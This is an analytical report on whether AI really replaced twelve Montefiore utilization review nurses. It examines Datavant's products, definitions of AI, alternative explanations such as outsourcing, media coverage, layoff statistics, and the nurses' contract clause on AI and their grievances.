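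| Record request automation | Takes in insurers' requests and returns the records | Software, with people for the exceptions | Sending clinicals |
| Denials management | Contests denials and looks for their causes | Staff, with software | Appeals |
| Audit management | Tracks and answers audits by insurers and the government | Software, used by the hospital's staff | Little |
| Risk adjustment coding | Estimates from charts how sick an insurer's members are | AI and human coders | None |

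The list includes no product for utilization review or prior authorization. This suggests that Datavant has no such product but doesn't prove it, because a company may build something for one customer or test a product before advertising it. Still, a company with AI that could do a utilization review nurse's job would have good reason to say so. Pennic (2026), in *R1 Unveils Phare Utilization Management on Phare OS*, reported that Datavant's competitor R1, which sells billing services to hospitals, had launched a utilization management product that uses AI to evaluate every hospital case in real time and so reduce denials over medical necessity.

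Datavant's closest product for contesting denials relies heavily on people. *Denials Management* offers "specialized staff" who work with the hospital's existing billing systems.

Two newer products are probably not the system Montefiore uses. Datavant (2026) launched Provider Exchange in late August, after the layoffs, and hospitals use it to request and receive records, not to send evidence to insurers. The Clinical Insights Platform, announced in March 2025 (Datavant, 2025), measures how much disease a population has. It is for health plans and for providers that take on financial risk for their patients' care. Datavant built it by integrating Apixio's products, which it had acquired in September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Datavant launches Clinical Insights Platform for providers, payers in VBC*.

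#### Where the company uses AI and where it uses clerks

In June 2026 Datavant advertised on its homepage "agentic workflows", in which AI carries out a series of steps with little supervision. It said these ran on "frontier LLMs", the most advanced large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Prism reported that Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website. On the June homepage, Datavant called itself a "data collaboration platform", though it mentioned AI in almost every part of its pitch. In a post about joining the Agentic AI Foundation, Datavant said its "core expertise" was connecting health data securely.

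Job advertisements can help check a company's marketing because they describe work the company has to pay for. In July 2026, Datavant advertised for a *Clinical AI Data Specialist*, an experienced medical coder who would write prompts and rules for language models, at $120,000 to $145,000 a year. The models were for its risk adjustment products, which are unrelated to defending a hospital stay.

Datavant advertised a job on the clerical side of its business, *Embedded ROI Processor*, in a listing that closed in May 2026 ("ROI" here means release of information). The person hired would process record requests in clients' electronic record systems, often from home, for $15 to $18.32 an hour. Applicants needed a high school diploma and six months of data entry experience. Datavant would measure the new employee's performance partly by charts per hour.

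A third advertisement, Datavant's *Denials Prevention Specialist PRN*, describes a "key liaison" between departments including billing and utilization review, so Datavant apparently assumes that someone else does the utilization review.

Kalathil's description of a company that "heavily uses A.I." is therefore fair to Datavant as a whole, but it isn't evidence of what Montefiore bought, because a hospital can hire records clerks from a company that also sells language models.

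### From the chart to the insurer

Datavant's descriptions and ordinary hospital practice give a fairly clear idea of how a product for sending records works, though the details at Montefiore may differ.

1. **A request comes in.** An insurer asks for evidence about a patient's stay. With record request automation, software collects the request over a digital link. Staff can follow all insurers' requests on one screen, a feature promoted in Datavant's *Health information management*.
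2. **Software finds the patient.** It matches the name, date of birth and dates of the stay to an entry in the hospital's record system. Fixed rules can do most of this.
3. **Someone or something chooses the pages.** This is the step on which the dispute depends.
4. **The packet goes through a quality check.** Datavant refers to "robust quality control processes" without specifying how much of the checking people do. Typically the check is for the right patient, the right dates and nothing that the insurer shouldn't see.
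5. **Software delivers the packet and records that it did so.** Cases that the software can't handle go to a person.

Much of this work is manual, even at Datavant's scale. Datavant says in *Health Data Retrieval*, which covers a service for those who need records from many providers, that its staff get records by hand from providers outside its network.

The invented patient with pneumonia shows how much the third step can vary. The 86% oxygen reading that qualified her for an inpatient stay was on the ambulance crew's scanned sheet, while the vital signs table gave a misleading 91%.

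A system with a fixed rule might send the doctors' notes, vital signs and drug orders from the past 24 hours. That packet would include the 91% but leave out the ambulance sheet, unless someone had written the rule to cover scanned documents. Text extraction would search the chart for terms such as "oxygen" or "room air". If it could also convert scanned images into text, it might find the 86%. A language model could process the whole chart, compare it with the criteria and write a paragraph on why she qualifies. A person could do any of these things, depending on their training and how many charts they must review an hour.

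The other four steps could be the same in every case. Nobody seems to dispute that Datavant's software sends the clinicals, but it could do so whether or not AI is involved in choosing them.

### Three possible installations

**A clerk selects the pages.** A Datavant or hospital employee opens the chart, selects the documents that the insurer usually wants, and sends them. The software transmits and tracks the packet. This would be an ordinary release-of-information service applied to hospital stays.

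**Software finds the relevant passages.** The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, described a system of this kind from the company Olive, which has since shut down. Doctors at New England Baptist Hospital used it for prior authorization. The software searched the chart for the information an insurer wanted, filled in the request form and sent it. When it couldn't find something, it alerted the staff, who looked for it. After the form was sent, a bot kept checking the insurer's site for an answer.

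**A model drafts the case for medical necessity.** DIHI's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations* describes a tool from Duke University's health innovation institute, applied to Ocrevus, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The user enters a patient's record number, and the tool retrieves the relevant parts of the chart. A language model then assesses whether the patient meets the criteria for the drug. If so, the tool drafts a cover letter and a checklist of records to include, which the user selects in the hospital's release-of-information system.

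Duke's tool handles requests for a drug, not hospital stays, but the same design would work for both. Hospitals have been trying out AI to help make their case to insurers for some time. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* draws on ethical evaluations of such tools in Stanford's own health system.

Full automation was still not standard in the summer of 2026. Epic, whose record system many large American hospitals use, had a new tool for dealing with insurers' prior authorization rules. Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) reports that the tool did not yet prepare or submit documentation of medical necessity, which were Epic's next steps.

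### Testing them against definitions of AI

The federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This part of the definition could cover a simple program that recommends a page because it contains the word "oxygen". But the definition also describes systems that automatically turn what they perceive into models and use those models to work out options. A list of search terms that an employee typed in probably doesn't meet that part of the definition.

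California's SB 1120, the law on AI in insurers' coverage decisions, defines AI as a system that can have more or less autonomy but must "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A language model clearly does this, but a program that always sends the last 24 hours of notes does not, because a person decided in advance what it would send.

Neither statute determines what the words mean in a private contract in New York. The part of the AI clause that Hughes quotes refers to "artificial intelligence technology" without defining it. If the rest of the contract doesn't define it either, an arbitrator would probably start from the ordinary meaning and perhaps consider what the negotiators said to each other. In early 2026, most people would have taken "AI" to mean language models and other software that learns from data. Some would have included any software that does a job that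 used to require judgment.

| Installation | Federal definition | California definition | Ordinary meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk selects the pages and software sends them | No | No | No |
| Software finds passages by fixed rules or search terms | Probably not | Probably not | Debatable |
| Software finds passages with a trained model | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A model drafts the case for necessity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

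The two kinds of software in the rows about finding passages could look identical to the user, because both show the relevant parts of a patient's chart on a screen. They differ in how they find those parts, which the user can't see and a hospital's executives may never have asked about.

The first row needs a qualification, because software that reads scanned pages generally uses a trained model to recognize the characters, and may also use one to help match records to patients. Read literally, California's definition would count a clerk's office that uses such software as using AI. That would make the label almost useless here, since few people would say that AI took over the nurses' work if a clerk chose every page. A more sensible test is whether AI chooses the evidence or writes the argument.

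### Which one fits Montefiore

Mathew said management had told the nurses that "someone is going to be clicking the needed clinicals" from the chart, which is the best clue to what the system does. Taken at face value, this means a clerk selects pages. That fits Prism's description of a tool that shortens the process of sending information to insurers, the hospital's phrase about helping with paperwork, and what Datavant sells and the staff it hires.

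The nurses' first impression, that the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike, suggests the same thing. Datavant offers hospitals extra staff to fill gaps, and says that automating record requests reduces the need for seasonal workers. A hospital with a month of unsent clinicals would have reason to buy either service.

But a person also does the clicking in Duke's system, following a checklist that a language model wrote, so Mathew's account fits all three installations. The clerk is the most likely because it needs only products Datavant is known to offer. Software that finds the passages is also quite possible. A model that drafts the case has the least support, since neither Datavant's list of hospital products nor the nurses' published accounts mention one.

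The hospital's statements don't settle whether Datavant's system is AI. In the summer, management denied that it was, but executives later said they did not know exactly which technology it uses. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't know how a system works can't know that it isn't AI. Different managers may have been speaking, or the denial may have been only about the screen that the nurses used. Both remarks are secondhand, and the only description the hospital has given under its own name is of a nonclinical program.

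The executives may really not know whether the system is AI. A hospital might buy a result, such as complete packets delivered to insurers on time, and leave the method to the vendor. Datavant could then start with clerks and later switch to an AI model, perhaps without telling the hospital, so the answer could change during the contract. But Montefiore could ask Datavant, and it has had months to do so while the grievance has been pending.

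The Bronx Times put questions to Datavant in July and did not hear back before publication.

The most useful document would be the statement of work, the part of a vendor's contract that lists what the customer is buying. It should name the Datavant product and show whether the price includes staff. If it lists only release of information by Datavant's clerks, the union's description of the system as AI would be very hard to defend. If it lists something like "automated identification of supporting documentation", the technical specifications would be needed to determine whether the system uses search terms or a trained model.

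The 12 nurses could also answer part of the question because they used the tool for several months. Neither the Bronx Times nor Prism reported what they saw on screen. If passages were already highlighted or a draft letter appeared, preparing the packet involved more than a clerk's clicks. Hospitals keep logs of who opens a patient's record. For the period after the nurses left, these would show whether the account that selected the clinicals belonged to a person or to software.

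## Whether AI replaced the nurses

AI replaces a worker when an AI system takes over the tasks that made up the job and the employer ends the job because it no longer needs the worker. Even if Datavant's system contains AI, AI may not have replaced the 12 nurses. A hospital can buy an AI product and, in the same year, cut jobs for unrelated reasons, or it can give the work to a contractor whose clerks do most of it by hand.

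Other kinds of job loss can look much the same from outside:

- outsourcing, in which another company's employees take over the work;
- transfer, in which the employer's remaining staff absorb it;
- cost-cutting that cites AI, in which the employer wants a smaller payroll and presents AI as the reason;
- dropping the work, so that nobody does it any more.

Hospitals outsourced union jobs long before language models existed, and they still do. *Hospital Workers Allege Retaliation in Struggle Over Outsourcing of Union Jobs* (Buer, 2026) describes more than 50 longtime workers at Dameron Hospital in California who received termination notices in February and were fighting to keep their jobs. Losing a job to a contractor hurts as much as losing it to software, but the distinction matters at Montefiore because the union's public case, and part of its case under the contract, is specifically about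 AI.

### Would the jobs have ended anyway?

A simple test of whether software caused the layoffs is whether these jobs would have ended in 2026 without Datavant's software or any similar product. The test has to cover similar products because, if Montefiore would otherwise have bought a competitor's system, the jobs would still have ended because of software.

The evidence suggests that the nurses would have kept their jobs without Datavant's tool. Shuler told Prism that the number of cases had returned to normal after the strike, so there was still work to do. Montefiore still has to send evidence to insurers to get paid, so it could hardly close the department that did this without replacing it. The nurses also worked with the tool for nearly three months before they learned they would be laid off. The hospital has not publicly offered another reason, such as a budget shortfall or a merger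 of departments. When reporters asked about the layoffs, its spokesman talked about investing in new technology.

The best rival explanation is that Montefiore cut the jobs to save money. The strike had left it with higher pay for its nurses and a bill for a month of temporary ones, and management may have been looking for savings wherever it could find them. A clerk with access to the record system can send pages through an insurer's portal without Datavant's help, so the hospital did not strictly need the software to do without the nurses. But both explanations could be true, because management could have wanted to offset the pay rise and used the software to do it.

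An internal memo making the business case for buying the software, if one exists, would be better evidence than anything published so far. Hospitals usually estimate how much a new system will save. If the expected savings were largely the 12 nurses' salaries, the software caused the layoffs, even if the hospital describes them differently.

Software without AI can end jobs, as databases ended many filing jobs. AI made no difference to the nurses if Montefiore would still have ended their jobs with people or fixed rules choosing the pages, under the same Datavant contract and with the same staff and links to insurers. That would be true even if the product contains some AI.

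### Five versions of what happened

The answer depends on who or what does the nurses' work now.

| Who does the work now | Would the jobs have ended without the software? | Did AI replace the nurses? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, including the choice of pages | No | Yes, if AI chooses the pages |
| A lower-paid clerk using software | Probably not | Only if AI supplies the judgment that the clerk lacks |
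| Datavant's staff | Perhaps | No, unless AI does most of the work for them |
| Montefiore's managers | Quite possibly | No |
| Nobody, for part of the work | Perhaps | Not for that part |

The union says software does the nurses' work. The World Socialist Web Site, citing the union, adds that Montefiore began automating utilization review earlier in the year. This agrees with Shuler's account but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the nurses' side. The nurses used the tool for months, which counts somewhat against the union's claim, because the hospital would not have needed 12 nurses to operate software that could do the whole job. However, a cautious hospital might well keep its staff until it trusted a new system.

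Mathew's remark that "someone" would click on the clinicals is the main evidence that a clerk is involved. She told the Bronx Times that management had not explained how the department would function after the layoffs, so it is unclear who this person would be. Whether AI replaced the nurses depends on what the software does for the clerk. If a model has already highlighted the passages that decide the case, the clerk and the model together do what a nurse did, and AI has replaced the nurse's judgment. If the clerk sends the same few documents every time, the hospital has replaced a skilled worker with a cheaper one.

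There is more support for the view that the work went to Datavant's own staff. Hughes writes that a contract replaced the jobs, and Kalathil, the union leader who has most often blamed AI, said the hospital gave the work to a company. Both describe outsourcing. Datavant advertises pay of $15 to $18.32 an hour for record processors, or $31,200 to about $38,100 for a full-time year of 2,080 hours. An experienced hospital nurse in New York City earns well over $100,000, so the contract could save money even if Datavant used no AI. However, there is no evidence that Datavant's staff actually work on Montefiore's cases.

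So far, only the nurses' suspicion supports the claim that managers are doing the work, and that suspicion is behind their second grievance. If managers are doing a large share of it, the software could not do the whole job, at least not yet.

Dropped work is the hardest to detect, because a denial that nobody appeals leaves little trace outside the hospital's accounts. Before the jobs had ended, the World Socialist Web Site predicted that fewer licensed nurses would "recognize exceptions and decide which denials require a challenge". Montefiore's own figures could show whether this happened. If insurers have denied as many stays since 12 July as before, and the hospital has appealed fewer of them, it has dropped some of the work.

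The size of the layoff suggests that several of these versions are true at once. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the nurses spent 60% of their hours finding and sending records and the rest judging cases and arguing them. Software that took over all the finding and sending would do the work of 0.6 × 12, or 7.2, nurses and leave enough for about five, but Montefiore kept none. Either the system does more than paperwork, other people do the rest, or nobody does. If it is a paperwork program, as the hospital describes it, the program alone can't explain why all 12 jobs ended.

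Most likely, Montefiore contracted out the nurses' work, software made this practical, and people somewhere still do part of it. AI may have been what made it practical, but there is no good evidence of that yet.

### A clearer case in Ohio

In November 2026, Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio was phasing out dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors and alert staff in an emergency. *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a local newspaper, the Springfield News-Sun, for the hospital's explanation. A spokesperson said the hospital was "upgrading patient monitoring technology" to bring critical information "closer to the bedside". The new equipment would send data straight to caregivers.

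The cause is much easier to establish here than at Montefiore. This hospital itself linked the jobs to the technology, and it could not safely have done without the technicians unless it had another way to get alarms to nurses.

It's less clear that AI is responsible. Wilkins calls the new technology AI, but the hospital's quoted statements don't use the term. Heart monitors have set off alarms by fixed rules for decades, and forwarding an alarm to a nurse's device doesn't require AI either. Some of the work seems to be moving to other people. A technician who watches a screen all day filters out false alarms before they reach a nurse, and unless the new system does that equally well, the nurses will have to. One local resident, who had talked to several nurses at the hospital, expected the change to "put more work on the nurses".

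The technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, was meeting with administrators about what would happen to those affected. As at Montefiore, "replaced by AI" may turn out to mean a combination of new equipment and extra work for the remaining staff.

### What became of the 12

Some of the 12 nurses whose jobs ended chose to retire, and the rest could claim other jobs at the hospital by seniority, so the layoff may not have left all 12 out of work. The Rupture Brief gives no numbers for either group, and it is unclear whether any of the nurses left for another employer.

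Retirement may not be entirely voluntary. Utilization review is desk work, and a nurse who has done it for years might not want, or be physically able, to go back to lifting patients on a ward. A nurse who retires for that reason has lost a job because of the reorganization, just like one who gets no other offer, but won't be counted as unemployed.

Transfers also hide the loss of jobs. When a displaced nurse fills a vacancy, the nurse stays employed, but the hospital has one less job to offer outsiders. An applicant who might have got that job never learns why it wasn't open. Montefiore could end up with 12 fewer nursing jobs than it would otherwise have had, even if none of its nurses becomes unemployed.

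The 12 nurses were a tiny part of the workforce. The Associated Press (2023) reported that as many as 3,500 nurses at Montefiore went on strike in January 2023, and 12 is about 0.34% of that figure. The number of nurses has probably changed since then, but not by enough to make 12 a large share.

### How an allegation became a fact

In its press release of 1 July, NYSNA said Montefiore "intends to replace" the nurses with AI-powered software. The Bronx Times attributed the claim to the union in a headline that ended "nurses' union says". Over the following months, other outlets reported the allegation as fact.

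As soon as the jobs ended, TechSpot published an article that opened by reporting that AI-powered software had replaced the nurses, and attributed this to the union only in the next paragraph. Futurism, the technology site that Wilkins writes for, ran the headline "Health Care Workers Furious as NYC Replaces Nurses With AI". The headline also named the wrong employer, since the nurses worked for Montefiore, a private hospital, and not for the city.

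The OECD's incident monitor classifies the layoffs as an "AI incident", its category for harm that has already happened, and calls the use of an AI system the "direct cause". The entry's AI-generated explanation mentions the hospital's defense but rejects it because "the layoffs are attributed to AI replacement". But the union made that attribution and news reports repeated it, so the entry treats the existence of the claim as evidence that it is true.

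The entry also lists the system's task as "reasoning with knowledge structures/planning". Neither Montefiore nor Datavant had published anything to support this. The monitor sorts cases into categories, and a field for the system's task encourages people to fill it in even when nobody outside the hospital knows the answer. A researcher who later counts incidents in the database could include Montefiore as a confirmed case of AI displacing workers, perhaps without reading the disclaimer.

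By September, *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* described the replacement as fact, without attribution. In December, Hughes opened with "according to the New York State Nurses Association". The news site Truthdig republished the article under the headline *Bronx Nurses Replaced by AI* (2026), which left out that qualification. A summary below the headline said that Datavant "will replace humans with technology to analyze insurance claims", but the nurses had worked for the hospital, building its case for payment, and their jobs had ended five months earlier.

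Claims that AI replaced the nurses grew firmer without better evidence. If anything, they became less certain between July and December, because the nurses themselves began to suspect that managers were doing some of the work.

### Counting layoffs that employers blame on AI

New York requires companies planning a mass layoff to file a notice under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Since March 2025, according to the National Law Review, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and employers that tick it must name the technology.

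HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that more than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year and none ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI tools. According to the National Law Review, either AI is playing no part in the state's mass layoffs or employers may be keeping quiet about it. A company might also cut jobs because it expects AI to take over the work next year, yet believe, fairly honestly, that automation has not contributed so far.

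A notice can also give a different cause. Pennic (2026) reported in *Altera Digital Health Files WARN Notice to Cut 133 Melville Roles* that Altera Digital Health, a health software company, told the state it would lay off 133 people at its office in Melville, New York, from 31 December because contracts were expiring.

Montefiore's 12 layoffs fall below the thresholds in New York's WARN Act. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) gives the minimum as 25 full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, and 250 otherwise. The law also covers the closing of a single operating unit, which might describe a department that disappears entirely, but that minimum is also 25. The hospital therefore did not have to file a notice, answer the question about automation, or give the 90 days' warning that the law requires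 for larger layoffs, and it gave the nurses 45 days' warning.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would require employers to disclose AI or automation as a factor in workforce reductions. The requirement would fall under the same WARN Act, so an employer would probably still not have to report a layoff of 12. This is a serious gap in the state's count, because if AI takes over hospital work one small department at a time, hardly any of those layoffs will be large enough to report.

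#### The private count

The most widely quoted private figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the totals through November. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported the firm's AI figures in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

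| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose 160% from the same months of 2025, while total job cuts fell 41%. AI's share of the total has therefore risen partly because employers are announcing fewer layoffs for other reasons.

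The monthly numbers vary widely. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, a jump far too sudden to reflect how fast companies are adopting AI. A few large employers can change the total, and some of their plans stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, noted that the companies citing AI that month included "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies".

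These figures are based on what employers say, which nobody verifies. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes that point and quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, on the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse: "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The article adds that an AI plan looks a lot like cost-cutting when the employer can't name the work being redesigned. Several studies summarized by 中财网 have also found no mass unemployment from AI so far, though layoffs are relatively more common at large companies that have adopted it, and workers early in their careers are more affected. The Montefiore nurses, some with decades of experience, don't fit that last pattern.

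New York's count of zero is hard to reconcile with the national share of more than a fifth. The two figures cover different employers and periods, but the gap is so wide that the audience probably matters too. A company sounds modern and efficient when it tells investors it is cutting jobs because of AI, but it gains nothing by telling a state labor department the same thing and could attract unwelcome attention. Employers may therefore overstate AI's role to investors and understate it to the state.

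Montefiore has more reason than most employers to understate AI's role. As a nonprofit, it has no shareholders to impress with its use of AI, and its union contract includes obligations that depend on whether a technology is AI. The union has the opposite incentive, because "replaced by AI" brought the nurses national coverage that "replaced by a records contractor" would not have. Each side's wording is therefore weak evidence of what happened.

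### Jobs in nursing and hospital offices

American hospitals show little sign of a wave of AI layoffs. Employers in health care and health products announced 45,082 job cuts through November 2026, 7% fewer than in the same months of 2025. November's total was high, at 7,345, but Blumenfeld links the sector's cuts that month to changes to Medicare. These totals include manufacturers, so the numbers for hospitals alone are smaller.

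Hospital systems that cut jobs often start with office jobs. UPMC, a large system based in Pittsburgh, announced in June that it would lay off 200 employees and eliminate 300 open positions. A spokesperson said the layoffs were mainly in nonclinical roles or roles dealing with members of its health plans (Halleman, 2026, *UPMC to lay off 200 employees, cut 300 open positions*).

So far, AI seems to have changed bedside nurses' work more than it has replaced nurses. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, follows a fictional nurse called Susan, a composite of real nurses' experiences, through a night shift. AI software sets her schedule, and she spends part of the night checking AI-written summaries of patients' charts for mistakes. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Susan still has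 a job, and the software has given her extra work, though a composite can't show how common any of this is.

Joe-Ann Fergus, who heads the Massachusetts Nurses Association, told Prism that hospitals are adding AI to what their workers already do, but will eventually try to automate the jobs. Her union was in a bitter contract fight with the state's largest hospital network at the time, so she had reason to stress the threat.

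If she is right, utilization review is a likely place for it to start. Utilization review nurses work at a desk with documents, never have to touch a patient, and produce results that the hospital can measure in dollars. The union's claim was plausible before anyone knew anything about Datavant's software, which may be why so many people repeated it without checking.

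## What the union contract says about AI

Montefiore's contract with its nurses does not forbid the hospital from replacing them with AI. Its AI clause requires the hospital to meet with the union, NYSNA, if AI reduces staffing, to look for ways to avoid the cuts. NYSNA says Montefiore laid off the 12 nurses without holding that meeting, and has filed a grievance. The nurses have since filed another grievance, about managers who may be doing the laid-off nurses' work.

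### What the clause covers

The best source for the clause's wording is Hughes, who quotes parts of it. The clause applies "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing, or if the technology interferes with or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients. Montefiore then has to meet with the union to "avoid those impacts".

So the hospital owes the union a meeting only if:

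- the technology is AI;
- the AI caused a change at the hospital; and
- the change was a cut in staffing, or it made nurses less able to care for patients.

NewYork-Presbyterian's contract has a similar clause, and more of its text is public. Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, quotes it as applying if "artificial intelligence technology directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees". In that case, management and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". AJMC called the commitments in the two hospitals' contracts "nearly identical", so this clause is a fair guide to the unquoted parts of Montefiore's. But the passage Hughes quotes from Montefiore's contract does not include the word "directly", which could matter a lot in a case about an outside vendor.

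A separate provision protects nurses' clinical judgment. The local news site Gothamist, which had a copy of Montefiore's tentative agreement, reported in February that nurses could use their judgment to override patient care decisions supplied by AI or machine learning. The Rupture Brief describes the provision as a ban on requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions.

This helps bedside nurses more than it helps the 12. A bedside nurse who thinks the software has recommended the wrong treatment can refuse to follow it, but a reviewer whose job has been eliminated no longer has any recommendations to refuse. The union could argue that eliminating a nurse's job is the most complete way to override her judgment, but the hospital would answer that choosing pages for an insurer isn't a patient care decision.

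### Why a duty to meet is not a ban on layoffs

Meeting in good faith means listening with an open mind, but the hospital doesn't have to give way. Under federal law, the duty to bargain in good faith similarly "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal". Montefiore would probably have complied with the clause if it had met the union twice in May, explained its contract with Datavant, heard the nurses' request to keep a licensed nurse on the final review, given its reasons for refusing, and then sent the same letters on 28 May.

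A ban on layoffs caused by AI would have required Montefiore to keep the 12 nurses employed or persuade the union to waive the ban.

A meeting can still be useful. Some of the 12 nurses retired, so the two sides might have agreed to shrink the department through retirements. The union could have asked for a trial in which nurses checked the packets sent to insurers. While Montefiore could still easily change its plans, the union could also have asked what the software does and who would handle the difficult cases.

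The nurses already had stronger terms on staffing. Their 2023 contract backed its standards with expedited arbitration and possible financial penalties, payable to the nurses, according to NYSNA. THE CITY reported in *Nurses’ union, Mount Sinai and Montefiore reach tentative agreement to end strike* (2026) that the 2026 deal kept the existing enforcement language on staffing ratios. Published accounts of the AI clause mention no such penalty.

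### The grievance over the missing meeting

Bloomberg Law reported the first grievance on 17 July, according to The Rupture Brief. In the grievance, the union accuses Montefiore of sending the layoff notices before holding the meeting that the clause requires. In an arbitration about what a contract means, the union normally has to prove its case, so missing evidence tends to favor the hospital. Only part of Montefiore's defense is public, and some of the answers below are ones it could give but has not.

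The union has to show that Datavant's system is AI, and so far it has published little evidence of this. Montefiore's executives say the clause may not apply because they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses. This is a weak reading of the contract, because the quoted wording makes the duty depend on what the technology causes, not on what the hospital knows about it. If ignorance were enough, any hospital could avoid such a clause by hiring a vendor and not asking what technology it uses.

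The hospital's argument is much better as a point about proof, because the union can't win unless someone shows what the system contains. But the union has ways to find out. Federal law requires an employer to give a union the information it needs to pursue a grievance, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, has expected employers to make a reasonable effort to get such information from their contractors. New York law also lets arbitrators issue subpoenas. If Montefiore never asked Datavant for the information, an arbitrator might hold that against the hospital.

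Kalathil attributes a slightly different argument to the hospital, that it is "not employing A.I." itself. On this view, the clause covers only AI that Montefiore runs, not Datavant's technology. The words Hughes quotes contain no such limit. The hospital would need to find that limit elsewhere in the contract, or show that the negotiators on both sides understood the clause that way.

Next, the union has to show that AI caused the job losses. A system can contain AI that didn't affect whether the hospital still needed the nurses. Montefiore could argue that a service contract ended the jobs, and that Datavant's clerks would have done the work even without AI. If Montefiore's clause includes the word "directly", it could add that a management decision came between the technology and the layoffs. That goes too far, because a manager decides every layoff, so the clause could never apply, and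 arbitrators generally avoid such readings. A more sensible meaning of "directly" is that AI took over the nurses' own tasks, rather than merely setting off a reorganization elsewhere in the hospital.

A cut in staffing is easier to show, because the department went from 12 nurses to none. But the hospital could argue that "staffing" refers to all its nurses. Montefiore agreed in the same contract to create new nursing positions, so its total number of nurses may have grown despite the layoffs. The phrase "current levels of employees" in NewYork-Presbyterian's contract allows the same argument. Under that reading, however, a hospital that was hiring on its wards could use AI to empty one department after another without ever having to meet with the union.

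The union could instead argue that the change undermines nurses' ability to care for patients. It would then need evidence about patient care, though the 12 nurses did not treat patients themselves.

The union's case about the meeting looks strong. Neither side has publicly described a meeting that took place before the letters went out, and Shuler says management did not respond when the union raised the changes in the nurses' work. Shuler also told Prism that the nurses did not receive proper notice.

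Montefiore's best answer may be that the union knew about the plan in advance. A union representative told the nurses about it on 6 May, 22 days before the letters and 67 days before the jobs ended. The hospital could say that the union had plenty of time to ask for a meeting, and that the 45-day notice left time to hold one. But the letters told each nurse that the position "will be eliminated", which sounds as if the decision had already been made.

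The hospital could also read the clause as requiring a meeting only after AI has reduced staffing. But the purpose of the meeting is to avoid such reductions, so an arbitrator would probably reject this reading and expect the two sides to meet before the layoff notices go out.

The grievance therefore depends mostly on whether Datavant's system is AI and whether the AI caused the layoffs. If clerks choose the pages and AI plays no real part, the union should lose, even if Montefiore treated the nurses badly. If AI chooses the pages, Montefiore has no good excuse for skipping the meeting.

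### The grievance about managers

The second grievance doesn't depend on AI. According to The Rupture Brief, the nurses suspect that managers are doing work that Datavant was supposed to cover and that the contract reserves for union members. Unions want such rules because an employer could otherwise shrink the bargaining unit by giving its members' work to supervisors.

To win, the union would have to show that the work belongs to the bargaining unit, that managers are doing it, and that no exception applies. Contracts of this kind often let managers do union work in an emergency, while training someone, or in trivial amounts. Montefiore might also say that its managers have always handled a few cases, or that they are only supervising a vendor. Correcting an occasional packet before it goes to an insurer looks like supervision, but writing the appeals that the 12 nurses used to write does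 not.

The two grievances conflict slightly. The more of the work managers do, the less AI can have taken over, which makes it harder to prove that AI caused the layoffs. The union can still pursue both, because some tasks may have gone to software and others to managers.

Montefiore has a similar problem. Its simplest answer to the complaint about managers is that Datavant's system does the work, but that would help the union show that technology replaced the nurses. The hospital could avoid both difficulties by saying that Datavant's staff do the work by hand, but that would mean admitting it outsourced the nurses' jobs, which raises a separate question under federal law.

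### What seniority gives a displaced nurse

Displacement rules determine which jobs employees can move to when their positions end, and at Montefiore they let the 12 nurses claim other jobs by seniority. City Council member Shirley Aldebol called the notice period a "45-day displacement clock" in NYSNA's press release, so the 45 days probably come from these rules.

Seniority protects a nurse more in a layoff if she can take a more junior nurse's job, which is known as bumping, than if she can claim only vacant jobs. A nurse discussing layoffs told the World Socialist Web Site (2025) that the layoff language in the NYSNA contract was 30 years old. The union had said it could do little more than secure "one of the vacancies that the hospital has available".

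Some hospital contracts go further. Under terms published by 1199SEIU, a large health workers' union, an employee who is losing a job can take the job of the least senior employee in the same job classification, if that person has less seniority. The employee losing the job has up to 24 hours to decide about a placement.

If a reviewer with 20 years' seniority uses a rule like that to take the job of a ward nurse with two years, the ward nurse has to look for work. She or he may never have heard of Datavant. Seniority also doesn't mean a reviewer can still run a busy ward, and contracts usually require the person claiming a job to be qualified for it.

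Montefiore could have followed every displacement rule and still broken the AI clause. The meeting was meant to find ways to avoid the cuts, while the displacement rules apply once the hospital has decided to make them.

### From a grievance to an arbitrator's order

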